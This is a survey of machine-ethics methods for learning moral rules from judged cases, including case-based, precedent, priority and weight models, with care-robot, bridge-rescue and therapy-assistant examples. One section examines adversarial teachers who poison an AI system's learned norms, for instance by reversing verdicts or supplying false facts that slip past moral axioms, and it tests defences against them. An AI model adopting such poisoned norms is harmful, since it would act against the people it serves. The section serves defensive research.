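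Negation as failure lets the robot act on incomplete information, but whoever writes the rule has to decide which way it errs. If its camera fails, the robot cannot derive that the resident is dressed, so it keeps the curtains closed and tells a fully dressed person that they are undressed. That mistake is mild and fairly cautious. Under the same program, the robot also assumes that a resident is calm when it has no evidence of distress, which is less cautious. In classical logic, where "not" means false rather than underivable, a request alone would not commit the robot to either action.

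### Learning from customer-service replies

In *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (2019), Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi set out to learn rules for monitoring customer-service staff, with future chatbots in mind. A company's code of conduct demands honesty, accuracy and confidentiality, but these terms are too open-textured for an expert to write down in advance what they require in every conversation. So a trainer judges particular replies, and a program searches for rules that fit the judgments. Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can grade duties from −2 to 2 as the Andersons do, so they describe each reply with plain facts instead. Their rules label a single reply as unethical rather than ranking two actions.

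In their main example, a customer asks about a product and the employee says that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to what the customer wants to know. The trainer judges the reply unethical, as a breach of honesty, because it uses a sensitive slogan to attract the customer. The full set of examples has five replies:

| Reply | Sensitive slogan? | Relevant? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
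| "Environmentally friendly" | Yes | No | Unethical |
| xxx | Yes | No | Unethical |
| yyy | Yes | No | Unethical |
| zzz | No | Yes | Not unethical |
| eee | No | Yes | Not unethical |

Only the top row describes a real kind of remark, and the other four are placeholders. The background knowledge consists of the two middle columns, entered as facts, and some general rules. One of these makes a reply irrelevant by default:

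`irrelevant(X) ← answer(X), not relevant(X)`

The learning program, XHAIL, works in three steps. It first lists the conclusions that the new rule must produce, here that the top three replies are unethical. For each of them it then collects every background fact that the designers allow in a rule, which gives "sensitive slogan" and "irrelevant", and replaces the particular reply with a variable. Finally, it deletes as many conditions as it can while still covering the three unethical replies and excluding the other two. The result is:

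`unethical(X) ← answer(X), sensitive_slogan(X), irrelevant(X)`

In a new exchange, a customer asks how large a load a washing machine holds, and the employee replies that local families build it. If someone has entered that remark as a sensitive slogan and nobody has entered it as relevant, the program derives that it is irrelevant and therefore unethical. If the customer instead asks which machine is best for the environment, and the employee recommends one as environmentally friendly, the reply is still a slogan, but it answers the question. The program will classify this good answer as unethical unless someone enters it as relevant. The program does not work out whether a remark is relevant, which is most of what a human supervisor would have to judge.

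The learned rule also has one more condition than its examples require. Every slogan in the table is irrelevant and every other reply is relevant, so either condition alone would fit all five verdicts. XHAIL is supposed to remove unnecessary conditions, so it is unclear why the published rule keeps both. With only the slogan condition, the rule would have classified the good answer about the environment as unethical regardless of its relevance.

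Dyoub and colleagues then added two more scenarios, and XHAIL learned a rule for each. The first forbids giving a client information about another client without authorisation, and the second forbids telling a customer bad things about a competitor, even if they are true. The second rule has no exceptions because no case required one, so an employee would break it by warning a customer that a competitor's heater had been recalled as a fire risk.

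The only evaluation Dyoub and colleagues report is running time on a laptop, which was 1.7 seconds to learn the slogan rule and 9.4 seconds to learn all three rules. They did not test the rules on replies that the trainer had judged but the program had not seen, so the experiment shows that the method can produce readable rules of this kind, but not how often the rules are right. They expect XHAIL to scale poorly because it considers all the positive examples at once and has to start over whenever a new case arrives. By 2020, they had moved to ILED, a program that revises its existing rules as cases come in. Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues later built the approach into a system of cooperating programs that monitors dialogues.

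### From insulin to the 2026 framework

A care-home example contains a clearer exception. Dyoub, Costantini and Letteri (2022), in *Care Robots Learning Rules of Ethical Behavior*, describe a robot called Hal, whose human teacher judges situations that are new to it. A resident named Carla asks Hal to fetch her some insulin that belongs to another resident, Dave. If Dave is diabetic, taking it would harm him. XHAIL gets six judged cases in which somebody has insulin. In three of them the records show that the person is not diabetic, and the teacher doesn't object to taking it. In the other three the records don't show this, and the teacher judges taking it unethical. The learned rule, without its bookkeeping conditions, is:

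`unethical(take_insulin_from(X)) ← person(X), not not_diabetic(X)`

The double negative puts the burden of proof on the robot. Taking someone's insulin is unethical unless the robot can show that the person is not diabetic, so Hal should refuse to take it from a resident it knows nothing about. A rule with the condition `diabetic(X)` would let Hal take it. The designers made the cautious rule easy to learn by giving the program a vocabulary that included "not diabetic" but lacked "diabetic".

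The rule refers only to the person who has the insulin. It would give the same result if Carla were about to die and Dave had a month's supply to spare, because none of the cases include her need.

A companion example shows that a verdict can depend on facts outside the learned rule. From judged cases during the COVID-19 pandemic, XHAIL learned that it is unethical to help a resident go out while that resident is positive for the virus. Another resident, Sara, who tested positive two days earlier, then asks for help getting to the gym. According to Dyoub and colleagues, Hal concludes that helping her would be unethical and refuses. But the learned rule requires the positive status and the outing to have the same time stamp. In one of the training cases, a resident is positive at time 2 and goes out at time 3, and the teacher doesn't object. Refusing Sara is sensible, but to reach that verdict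 Hal also needs a rule about how long a positive result stays valid, and XHAIL has not learned one.

These two examples are also demonstrations, with no test on unseen cases, though Dyoub and colleagues planned to collect many scenarios for training and evaluation.

In *Towards Practical Ethics for AI*, Dyoub and Lisi (2026) build on this series of small systems to propose a modular framework for deriving practical ethical rules from experience. They review about two decades of machine ethics and suggest that moral norms could emerge from reasoning about particular situations in different domains, and evolve over time. They illustrate the framework's potential with a couple of medical case studies. For norms to evolve, a learner must be able to revise its rules as judgments change, which XHAIL could do only by starting over. Case studies can show that a framework produces sensible rules in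 selected situations, but measuring how often its rules are wrong would require a large collection of judged cases like the one planned in 2022.

### Moral axioms against bad teachers

All these rules depend on the people who supply the verdicts. If a prankster reversed the five verdicts in the slogan example, XHAIL would learn a rule against relevant answers that contain no slogan. Any system that learns from the public faces this risk. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release because it had picked up racism and misogyny from Twitter users.

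Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, argues that the problem affects every system that learns its norms entirely from other people. He borrows a character called Gullible Joe, who believes whatever his friends tell him, including that the moon is made of cheese. Even if they were right, Joe wouldn't know it, because his belief would be true only by luck. He would also have believed them if they had been wrong. A program that learns "do not harm people" from its trainers is in the same position. The trainers could easily have been malicious, joking or tired, and the program would have learned the opposite. Joe could check his belief by observing the moon, but Olson thinks no observation can settle a moral question, so the program needs some basic moral norms that don't come from its trainers.

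The argument assumes that there are objective moral truths and that people can know the basic ones by intuition. Without that assumption, building in basic norms only makes the system depend on luck in who designs it instead of who trains it, since different designers might have chosen different norms. Building them in still helps in practice, because reading and disputing a handful of norms is much easier than checking the motives of everyone who might teach the system.

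Olson and Forbus (2023) built a learner of this kind in *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*. It records each norm as a behaviour, a context and an evaluation (obligatory, optional or impermissible). Each statement from a person counts as evidence for one or more evaluations. In Olson's settings, a reliable statement that something is impermissible puts a weight of 0.9 on that evaluation and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The lower bound on support for the evaluation is then 0.9, and the upper bound, which includes the uncommitted weight, is 1. The program accepts the norm if the average of the two bounds is at least 0.9. One such statement gives an average of 0.95, which is enough if no other statement opposes it.

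The safeguard is a list of moral axioms that testimony cannot change. Olson's version has seven. Six are prohibitions: harming someone, restricting their freedom, treating them unfairly, denying them necessary resources, lying, and breaking an agreement. The seventh is an obligation to help. When the program can derive a verdict from an axiom, it adopts that verdict and disregards testimony. Otherwise it follows the testimony.

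The derivations use the principle that every more specific version of an impermissible act is also impermissible. This principle comes from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. To evaluate kicking a dog, the program sets up an imaginary situation in which someone kicks a dog and the kick harms it. Its background knowledge classifies a dog as an agent, and kicking an agent as a way of harming one. Someone in the situation is therefore harming an agent, which the axiom forbids. The verdict stays the same no matter how many people say that kicking dogs is good.

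### The Inverted World

Olson and Forbus tested the learner with material from developmental psychology. When psychologists ask whether an act would be acceptable if an authority allowed it, people typically still condemn moral wrongs, such as hitting, but accept breaches of convention, such as a boy entering the girls' bathroom. Olson and Forbus collected 133 descriptions of such acts from published studies and turned them into 109 distinct norms, of which 34 were moral and 75 conventional.

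They then reversed every evaluation to create what they called the Inverted World, where people say that it is obligatory to hit others, talk back to the teacher and eat with one's fingers. They trained the program on this testimony, once with the axioms and once without. It was supposed to reject the inverted moral norms but adopt the inverted conventions, because nothing is morally wrong with eating with one's fingers where everybody does so. It got the following numbers right:

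| Type of norm | With axioms | Without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions (27) | 27 | 0 |
| Moral obligations (7) | 1 | 0 |
| Conventions (75) | 74 | 75 |

The program with axioms misclassified only one convention, talking back to the teacher, which its background knowledge linked to harm. It also reached two correct moral verdicts for unexpected reasons. For example, it classified coercing someone with a gun as wrong because it causes harm, not because it restricts freedom, which is a minor mistake. With ordinary testimony, both versions classified all 109 norms correctly.

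The program almost always failed on obligations because, unlike prohibitions, they don't extend from a general act to all its specific forms. If harming is forbidden, every specific way of harming is forbidden. But an obligation to help doesn't make every specific way of helping obligatory, since nobody can help everyone in every way. From the axiom about helping, the program could infer only more general obligations, such as to interact with people, so it could not reject the statement that one should not help an injured person. Olson and Forbus suggest adding more specific obligations, or having the program consider what would happen if nobody helped, so that a failure to help could count as harm.

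The perfect score on prohibitions is impressive, but it comes from a favourable test. Where the published studies disagreed about whether an act was moral or conventional, Olson and Forbus chose the label that fitted their axioms. Olson also added 120 facts and 20 rules to the background knowledge by hand, including a rule that banishing someone because of a disability is discrimination. The result shows that the axioms block bad testimony when the background knowledge already identifies which acts are harmful or unfair, but not how often the program would recognise a kind of harm that the background knowledge doesn't cover. The test also didn't include false statements of fact. A teacher who got the program to accept that kicking doesn't hurt dogs could get round the axiom without disputing it.

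The seven axioms also have a drawback, which is that they have no exceptions and nobody can override them. A surgeon has to cut a patient open, and if the program classifies cutting as harm, the axiom against harm forbids the operation. Olson and Forbus reply that such contradictions are useful because they reveal dilemmas, which a system could resolve by comparing degrees of harm, or which people could eliminate by improving the world, as they did by inventing anaesthesia. That is a reasonable way to find dilemmas, but the tested program cannot yet resolve them. A doctor's testimony that surgery is permissible would have no effect, because the axioms block true exceptions as well as the false ones a bad teacher might teach.

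Olson's system does handle exceptions elsewhere, where people state norms about their own affairs. A program called SocialBot shares users' likes and dislikes only as each user permits, and later statements can add exceptions to earlier ones. In one test, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids the program to tell Socrates his drink preferences, and then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the program declines to say. SocialBot gave the expected response in all 1,536 test dialogues, but Olson and a colleague constructed the dialogues, and all were about sharing preferences.

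### When experts write the exceptions

The curtain rule is a SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rule. People wrote it using a procedure that Townsend and others published in 2022, rather than learning it from cases. Philosophers, lawyers and domain experts draft a rule from general principles and a list of the robot's capabilities, then look for conflicts and refine the rule until none remain. Troquard and colleagues translate the finished rule into logic. For each exception in turn, they write a clause for the situation in which all the earlier exceptions hold but the next one doesn't. The translation grows at most with the square of the rule's length, but working out what follows from a large set of such rules can be as hard as the hardest problems in propositional logic.

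To learn the same curtain rule, a learner would need a case involving a distressed, undressed resident. Suppose a teacher judges only that the robot should open the curtains for a calm, dressed resident and keep them closed for a calm, undressed one. The simplest rule that fits is `open ← asked, dressed`, which wrongly keeps the curtains closed for a distressed, undressed resident. Such cases are rare, and a care home shouldn't have to wait for one to go badly. An expert can anticipate the situation and write the exception down.

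On the other hand, experts can write only the exceptions that occur to them, and they have to put each one into words. A learner can use the verdicts of a nurse who recognises a wrong decision but can't state the rule behind it. It can also learn an exception that nobody foresaw, once a case reveals it. But it may learn the wrong exception because a verdict was mistaken or malicious, or because two features happened to occur together, as slogans and irrelevance did in the customer-service examples.

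The two methods can work together, since both produce rules that a solver can run and a person can read. Dyoub and colleagues' customer-service program already combined its three learned rules with a hand-written rule against giving customers incorrect information. In *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, they argue that ethicists should approve any rule a program generates before an agent relies on it. A nurse reviewing `open ← asked, dressed` might well ask what happens when the resident is panicking.

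## Priorities and weights of reasons, learned from past decisions

A nurse who thinks the robot should have opened the curtains can usually say why, for example because the resident was panicking. GenEth and XHAIL could not use that answer, because they learn from descriptions of cases and verdicts without reasons. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges explain why one side won, and later judges have to decide similar cases consistently with that explanation. Several researchers have adapted this practice to teach artificial agents which reasons take priority over others. Alcaraz and colleagues instead give each reason a numerical weight and estimate the weights from judged cases.

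### Horty's reason model of precedent

The philosopher John Horty turned the legal practice into a formal theory called the reason model. In this model, a case consists of a situation, the reason for the decision, and the outcome. The situation is a set of factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour the plaintiff or the defendant. The reason is one or more of the factors that favour the winner.

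When a court decides a case, it ranks the reason for its decision above all the opposing factors in the situation, both singly and together. It also ranks any stronger reason above them, because if one factor was enough to win, that factor plus another on the same side would have been enough too. Formally, if a court decides situation X for one side because of reason R, it ranks a set V of factors favoring that side above a set U of opposing factors whenever V contains R and X contains U. A later court must not rank U above V if an earlier court has already ranked V above U.

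Liu, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers*, illustrate the model with lawsuits over trade secrets. The plaintiff claims that the defendant misused a secret, and six factors can bear on the claim:

- p1: the defendant got the secret by deceiving the plaintiff
- p2: the defendant got the secret by bribing one of the plaintiff's employees
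- p3: the plaintiff had taken security measures
- d1: the information is available elsewhere
- d2: anyone could work out the secret by taking the product apart
- d3: the plaintiff had voluntarily told outsiders

There are two precedents. In the deception case, the situation was {p1, p3, d1, d3}, and the court decided for the plaintiff because of p1. It thereby ranked p1 above d1, above d3, and above the two together. In the bribery case, the situation was {p2, d1, d3}, and the court decided for the defendant because of d3, which ranks d3 above p2. These rankings force the outcome in some new situations and leave others open:

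| New situation | Outcome | Why |
|---|---|---|
| p1, p3, d1 | Plaintiff must win | The defendant could win only because of d1, which ranks below p1 |
| p1, d1, d3 | Plaintiff must win | The court in the deception case relied on p1 alone, so p3 is not needed |
| p2, d3 | Defendant must win | The plaintiff could win only because of p2, which ranks below d3 |
| p2, d1 | Open | The court in the bribery case relied on d3, so nobody has ranked d1 against p2 |
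| p2, p3, d3 | Open | The plaintiff in the bribery case had not taken security measures |
| p2, d2 | Open | Neither precedent involved d2 |

In the situation with p2, p3 and d3, a court can decide for the plaintiff, but it has to rely at least partly on the security measures (p3), because bribery (p2) alone ranks below d3. Lawyers call this distinguishing a precedent. The court's decision then becomes a precedent itself. For example, if a court decides a case with p2 and d2 for the plaintiff because of the bribe, later courts have to rank bribery above the ease of taking the product apart (d2).

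Horty also has a "result model" for courts that announce only who won, which treats all the winner's factors together as the reason. Under it, the deception case shows only that p1 and p3 together outrank d1 and d3, and the bribery case shows only that d1 and d3 together outrank p2. Of the three forced outcomes in the table, only the top one is still forced. A judge who gives a narrow reason therefore decides more future cases than a judge who gives only a verdict. This is useful if the reason is right but harmful if it is careless.

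### Building an agent's norms case by case

Horty and fellow philosopher Ilaria Canavotto propose building up an artificial agent's norms in the same way. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues on a 2023 seminar, summarises the proposal and gives a robot childminder as a possible application. In a talk on the same work, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) described the resulting body of norms as "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances".

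Suppose a child who has finished her homework asks a household robot for another cartoon after bedtime on Monday. Her mother refuses because it is past bedtime, so the robot ranks bedtime above finished homework. On Thursday the child asks again, and there is no school the next day. Her father allows it because of the day off. His decision is consistent with Monday's because the day off is a new factor, but he could not consistently have allowed it because the homework was done. The robot now also ranks a day off above bedtime. When a babysitter comes on the eve of the next school holiday, the robot can allow a late cartoon without asking anyone. If the child has a fever that evening, the past decisions don't settle whether to allow one.

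Neither parent had to state a general rule about bedtimes, and each could respond to the circumstances of the evening. The robot can also identify situations its precedents don't settle and ask what to do in those. GenEth, by contrast, gives verdicts even in situations quite unlike the cases it learned from. The drawback of Horty's more cautious approach is that a robot with few precedents would have to ask very often.

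The approach still requires someone to identify the factors and say which side each one favours. Like GenEth's lower bounds, it assumes that a factor always favours the same side. In the AXAIS project, according to the Vienna research fund WWTF, Horty, Ciabattoni and Mateis aim to combine language processing, logic and legal reasoning to translate large bodies of norms, such as traffic codes, into a form that AI systems can use and explain. They also want to derive complex norms from simple decisions, much as lawyers reason from cases.

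### When precedents conflict

An agent's precedents will sometimes contradict one another if several people supply them. Horty's original rule allows only decisions that keep the whole set of precedents consistent, so once the set contains a contradiction, the rule allows no decision at all. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto develops Horty's suggestion that a new decision may repeat existing contradictions but must not add any.

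Her example concerns people who have moved abroad and ask to change the country where they pay income tax. Mr A had a permanent job in the new country but had spent only a month there, and the court refused his request because of the short stay. Mrs B had also spent only a month there and had a permanent job, as well as a bank account, and the court granted her request because of the job. The two decisions contradict each other because the court ranked the short stay above the job in Mr A's case and below it in Mrs B's.

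Mr C has a permanent job abroad, has spent a month there, and still owns a house in his home country. If the court granted his request because of the job, it would rank the job above the short stay and the house together. No court has done that, so the decision would add a new contradiction with Mr A's case, where the short stay alone was enough for refusal. Refusing Mr C's request because of the short stay would only repeat the decision in Mr A's case, so the court must refuse. If Mr C had no house, his case would be as strong as Mrs B's, and the court could decide either way.

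Canavotto proves that however many contradictions the precedents contain, a court always has at least one permitted decision and never has two contradictory obligations. She also gives a practical test, under which a decision is forbidden only if some precedent contradicts it and no precedent supports it. A precedent supports a decision if the same side won for the same or a weaker reason, against at least the same opposing factors. With ten factors on each side, comparing every pair of opposing reasons would take over a million comparisons, whereas her test takes at most two hundred when there are a hundred precedents.

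Sometimes both outcomes are permitted although each contradicts a precedent. Canavotto suggests then choosing the decision that fewer precedents contradict and at least as many support. This is sensible for a court, but a household robot may have many precedents of one kind only because the same situation came up every evening. The method also doesn't remove mistakes, so if the court decided Mrs B's case wrongly, that case will keep supporting similar decisions until someone deletes it.

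### Learning priorities from a moral advisor

The childminder's precedents come from people who decide cases themselves, but an agent can also act first and accept correction afterwards. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this for an agent that learns its job by trial and error. When the agent does something wrong, a moral advisor (the paper's "moral judge") tells it what it should have done and why.

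Their example is a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. People wander about at random and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the robot pulls them out. If the robot moves onto a square of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person in. Two defeasible rules cover the moral side of the job:

`wait ← person_on_bridge`

`rescue ← person_drowning`

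The robot applies its rules using another of Horty's formal theories, in which a rule can be defeated by a conflicting rule of higher priority. At each step, it finds the rules whose conditions hold and sets aside any that are defeated. It then blocks every action that would violate the remaining rules, and chooses among the other actions by how well they serve the delivery. If two rules conflict and neither has priority, the robot picks one at random.

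Suppose someone is drowning, someone else is standing on the bridge in between, and the robot has not learned which rule takes priority. It happens to pick the rule about waiting and stands still. The advisor says it should have rescued the person in the water because that person was drowning. The robot checks whether it has a rule connecting this reason to this action and adds one if it doesn't. It then ranks that rule above every rule it followed when it made the mistake. In this case it already has the rule, so it only records that rescuing outranks waiting.

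Baum and colleagues point out that people already criticise one another in this way, so an advisor needs no training in logic. But the robot generalises much further from a correction than a court does from a precedent. In Horty's reason model, a court may decide differently when a new case has a further factor favouring the side that lost. The robot's priority holds between the rules themselves, so it will put rescuing first even if three people are on the bridge or a lifeguard is already swimming towards the person in the water, unless someone teaches it another rule.

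The procedure also has trouble with contradictory advice. It only adds priorities, so if a second advisor corrected the robot in the opposite direction, each rule would be ranked above the other. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

### The bridge experiments

Dargasz (2025) built and tested such an agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. The agent has three neural networks: one for delivering the package, one for rescuing people, and one for recognising moves that would push somebody off the bridge. A separate reasoning unit stores the rules and selects which network should control or restrict the agent.

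In the main test, one person walks back and forth across the bridge while another walks along the far shore and eventually falls in at a dangerous spot. Dargasz first trained the delivery and rescue networks for 3,000 episodes each. The agent then received feedback over 100 episodes and learned both rules and the intended priority of rescue. The advisor was a program with hand-written rules, so the experiment doesn't show how well the agent would learn from people, who might be inconsistent or word their reasons differently.

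For comparison, Dargasz trained another agent without any explicit rules, using a method by Rodriguez-Soto and others. This agent received a single numerical reward that combined delivering, rescuing and not pushing people, with enough weight on the moral part that the best strategy would always put it first. Dargasz then ran each agent for 1,000 episodes:

| | Agent with learned rules | Agent with a combined reward |
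|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The agent with learned rules did what its advisor had taught it. It made a rescue in every episode where someone was in the water. It detected a conflict between its duties in 44 episodes and made 44 pushes, so it seems to have pushed people only when they were in the way of a rescue.

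But the other agent behaved better. It had learned that it could wait a step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the swimmer in time, so it never had to push anyone. The two duties conflicted only for a moment, but the priority led the first agent to treat the conflict as a real choice between two people. Dargasz assumes that the advisor doesn't know how long a person can stay afloat or how likely a collision is to push someone in, and argues that rushing to the rescue is reasonable under that uncertainty. This is fair to the advisor, but an agent that could estimate those things itself would have no reason to ignore them.

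The comparison agent's success also depended on knowledge specific to this world. It learned where the person on the shore would fall and waited there, so it had more people to rescue. The agent with rules kept working on its delivery until somebody was in the water, and often finished before that happened.

Dargasz then made the world less predictable and started every episode in the dilemma. A collision now pushed the person off the bridge with a probability of 50%, and a person in the water drowned with a fixed probability at each step:

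| Chance of drowning per step | Successful rescues in 1,000 episodes | People pushed off the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 761 | 456 |
| 11% | 719 | 458 |
| 30% | 413 | 450 |

The agent followed the same priority throughout. At the highest risk of drowning, it pushed more people into the water than it rescued, and Dargasz concedes that people may object to the priority more strongly there. A ranking of reasons doesn't account for the chance that an action will succeed. An advisor who saw these results might want to reverse the priority above some level of risk, but could not express this because the agent's rules depend only on whether someone is drowning.

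The experiments showed another gap between a rule and how an agent carries it out. The advisor's program counted any move onto an occupied bridge as a violation, but the network had learned from its reward only to avoid pushing people. The agent therefore walked onto the bridge while someone was on it and stopped just short of them. The advisor kept correcting the agent, although the agent's reasoning was already what the advisor wanted. A person who reads the rule `wait ← person_on_bridge` would probably assume, as the advisor did, that "wait" means staying off the bridge. In a system like this, the rule's meaning depends partly on the network and the reward that trained it.

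### A therapy assistant that learns to report a risk

The same way of learning can apply to a language model. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a "moral module" that holds an agent's rules and determines which kinds of action the rest of the system may take. The paper's example is an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules, to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. The second rule has priority, so a patient can allow the assistant to share something private.

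A patient writes to an assistant that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, so the rule about protecting data applies. He has expressed no wish, and no other rule applies. The assistant therefore may not tell the emergency services where he is, and it does nothing. An advisor objects that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The module has no rule about reporting foreseeable harm, so from this single correction it adds one and ranks it above the rule about protecting data.

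Suppose the patient adds a request not to intervene. The rule about wishes then also applies, and it conflicts with the new rule. The advisor has never compared the two, so the module permits either action and leaves the choice to the language model. The patient can therefore remove the protection that the correction gave him just by asking, unless the model chooses well or an advisor steps in again. A real assistant would need an answer before the first such message arrived, although one could argue that the module is right not to guess, since how far to respect a suicidal patient's wishes is a hard question.

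If an advisor later ranked reporting above the patient's wishes as well, reporting would defeat privacy and the patient's wishes even when both applied, although nobody had judged whether privacy and an explicit wish might together outweigh a small risk of harm. In Horty's model of precedent, a court can rank combinations of factors, but it needs a suitable precedent for each combination. Numerical weights remove that need because the weights of separate reasons can be added.

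### Reasons with weights

In Alcaraz and colleagues' model, a reason is a fact that counts for or against an action with a certain weight. An action's score is the total weight of the reasons for it minus the total weight of the reasons against it. The actions with the highest score are permissible, and if there is only one, it is required.

Other facts change the weight of a reason without being reasons themselves. An amplifier increases the weight, an attenuator reduces it, and an undercutter cancels it. Amplifiers and attenuators are called modifiers. A modifier can have modifiers and undercutters of its own, so the calculation starts with the facts that no other fact affects and works towards the reasons.

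In the main example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece is sitting next to you, and you can eat the cake or give it to her. Your promise is a reason of weight 2 for eating it, and so is the pleasure you would get. Your niece's hunger is a reason of weight 3 for giving her the cake, and the pleasure she would get is a reason of weight 2. But she stole a toy from another child today, which is a reason of weight 3 against rewarding her. The totals are 2 + 2 = 4 for eating the cake and 3 + 2 − 3 = 2 for giving it away, so you should eat it.

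You then learn two more facts. Your niece sincerely regrets the theft. Her regret is an attenuator of weight 2, so it reduces the weight of the reason against rewarding her from 3 to 1. Your mother, who has seen the hungry look on a video call, releases you from your promise. Her release is an undercutter, so the promise no longer counts at all.

| Additional facts | Eat the cake | Give it to your niece | Verdict |
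|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 2 | Eat it |
| Regret only | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Release only | 2 | 2 | Either |
| Regret and release | 2 | 4 | Give it away |

Either fact alone makes both options permissible, but the two together require you to give the cake away. A system of priorities could reproduce this, but only with a separate ranking for each combination of facts. The model is also easy to interpret, since anyone who disagrees with a verdict can point to the weight or modifier they would change.

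### Fitting the weights to judged cases

Alcaraz and colleagues chose the weights in the cake example by hand, but to learn weights from cases they use a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm works with ten candidate lists of weights at a time. Each list gives every reason, modifier and undercutter a weight between 0 and 5, starting at 2.5. The algorithm scores each list by the number of training cases in which it gives the right set of permissible actions. It keeps the best lists and replaces each of the others with a mixture of two parent lists, with one weight changed at random. After 100 rounds it returns the best list it has found.

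The algorithm learns only the weights. People have to specify in advance which facts are reasons, which actions they favour, and which facts modify or undercut which others. Alcaraz and colleagues suggest that ethicists or other experts could supply this structure.

A program generated synthetic cases to test the algorithm. It built a random network of reasons and modifiers with hidden weights, drew 500 cases from it, and calculated the correct verdict for each. The algorithm trained on 200 of the cases and predicted the verdicts in the other 300. With 50 considerations (reasons, modifiers and undercutters together), it predicted about 90% correctly. With 100 considerations, it still predicted well over 80% correctly, although the 200 training cases were a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of considerations.

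The simplest formula for how modifiers change a weight adds or subtracts the modifiers' weights, as in the cake example. Three others multiply or divide. Alcaraz and colleagues tried all four, including on cases that the program had generated with a different formula, and average accuracy stayed between 90.3% and 95.7%.

The algorithm's accuracy on the test cases also stayed above 90% when Alcaraz and colleagues replaced the verdicts in up to 40% of the training cases with random ones. This tolerance of wrong verdicts is an advantage over GenEth, which needs consistent ones. But random errors are the easiest kind to overcome, because they don't bias the weights in any particular direction. If 40% of the verdicts came from people who all undervalued privacy, the algorithm would probably give it too little weight too.

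Part of the accuracy comes from the structure. When Alcaraz and colleagues skipped the learning and gave every consideration a weight of 2.5, they still got between 62% and 73% of the verdicts right, depending on the formula. They estimate that good weights contribute 30 to 40 percentage points, but their averages imply a smaller gain of about 22 to 28 points. A user who supplied the wrong structure would lose some of the accuracy that the right one provides, but none of the four experiments tests a wrong structure.

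The larger limitation is that the program produced the "correct" verdicts by weighing reasons. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm can recover weights, or something close enough to them, when the verdicts come from weights, but not that human moral judgments come from weights. Alcaraz and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method on real cases and that it is not ready for use.

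### Verdicts that fixed weights cannot reproduce

The Andersons rejected fixed weights on duties, and no positive fixed weights fit the verdicts they used to train MedEthEx. Suppose each point has a weight of n for non-maleficence, b for beneficence and a for autonomy. The ethicists wanted the health worker to accept the religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic, although accepting it scored 3 points more on autonomy and 4 points less on each of the other duties, so 3a must be greater than 4(n + b). For the patient who refused chemotherapy, they preferred trying again to change the patient's mind, which scored 2 points more on each of non-maleficence and beneficence and 2 points less on autonomy, so n + b must be greater than a.

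The antibiotic verdict requires a point of autonomy to weigh at least a third more than a point of non-maleficence and a point of beneficence combined, but the chemotherapy verdict requires it to weigh less than the two combined. Negative weights could satisfy both inequalities, but the other two training verdicts rule them out, so no fixed weights can reproduce even these four verdicts.

The model of Alcaraz and colleagues can reproduce them, because it doesn't have to multiply a score by a weight. Let the patient's refusal be a reason of weight 2 for accepting it, with an amplifier of weight 6 if the refusal is fully autonomous. Let some harm be a reason of weight 2 for trying again, severe harm a reason of weight 4, some lost benefit a reason of weight 1, and a large lost benefit a reason of weight 3. The totals then agree with the ethicists in every case:

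| Treatment refused | Accept | Try again | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic | 2 + 6 = 8 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Accept |
| Drug for a passing virus | 2 | 1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | Try again |
| Removal of a facial growth | 2 | 3 | Try again |

The amplifier isn't essential to this solution. We could treat full autonomy as a separate reason of weight 6 for accepting the refusal, and all the totals would be the same. The solution works because respecting a fully autonomous refusal counts for four times as much as respecting any other refusal, whereas the Andersons' scale allows at most one and a half times as much (3 points against 2).

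Other sets of verdicts do require modifiers or undercutters. In the trade-secret example, the precedents rank deception (p1) above voluntary disclosure (d3), and disclosure above bribery (p2). Suppose courts then rank bribery above the ease of taking the product apart (d2), and d2 above deception. Horty's model allows all four rankings, because no pair of reasons is ranked both ways. But if each reason has a fixed weight, the rankings require deception to weigh more than itself, which is impossible.

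An undercutter can remove the circle and let all four rankings hold if d2 cancels the weight of deception, perhaps because the defendant gained little by lying about something anyone could have worked out. So weights with modifiers and undercutters can answer the Andersons' objection, but only if somebody puts the right ones into the structure, since the genetic algorithm cannot add them. That person should also be able to explain why a product being easy to take apart cancels the weight of deception but not of bribery.

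## How far a set of cases fixes a moral rule

Every method described so far uses a limited number of judged cases to produce a rule for cases that nobody has judged. This can go wrong in several ways. Many rules may fit the same cases. A feature that counted for an action in the old cases may count against it in a new one. A rule that contains a word such as "harm" can't be applied until somebody decides what the word covers. And the people who judged the cases may have been wrong.

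### Four thresholds that fit one case

In the Andersons' first driving case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object. The right action is to leave the driver in control, which scores 2 points higher on autonomy than the alternative and the same on everything else. A rule with a single lower bound on autonomy has to cover this differential of 2 and exclude its negative, −2. Bounds of −1, 0, 1 and 2 all work. GenEth returns −1 because it searches for the most general rule.

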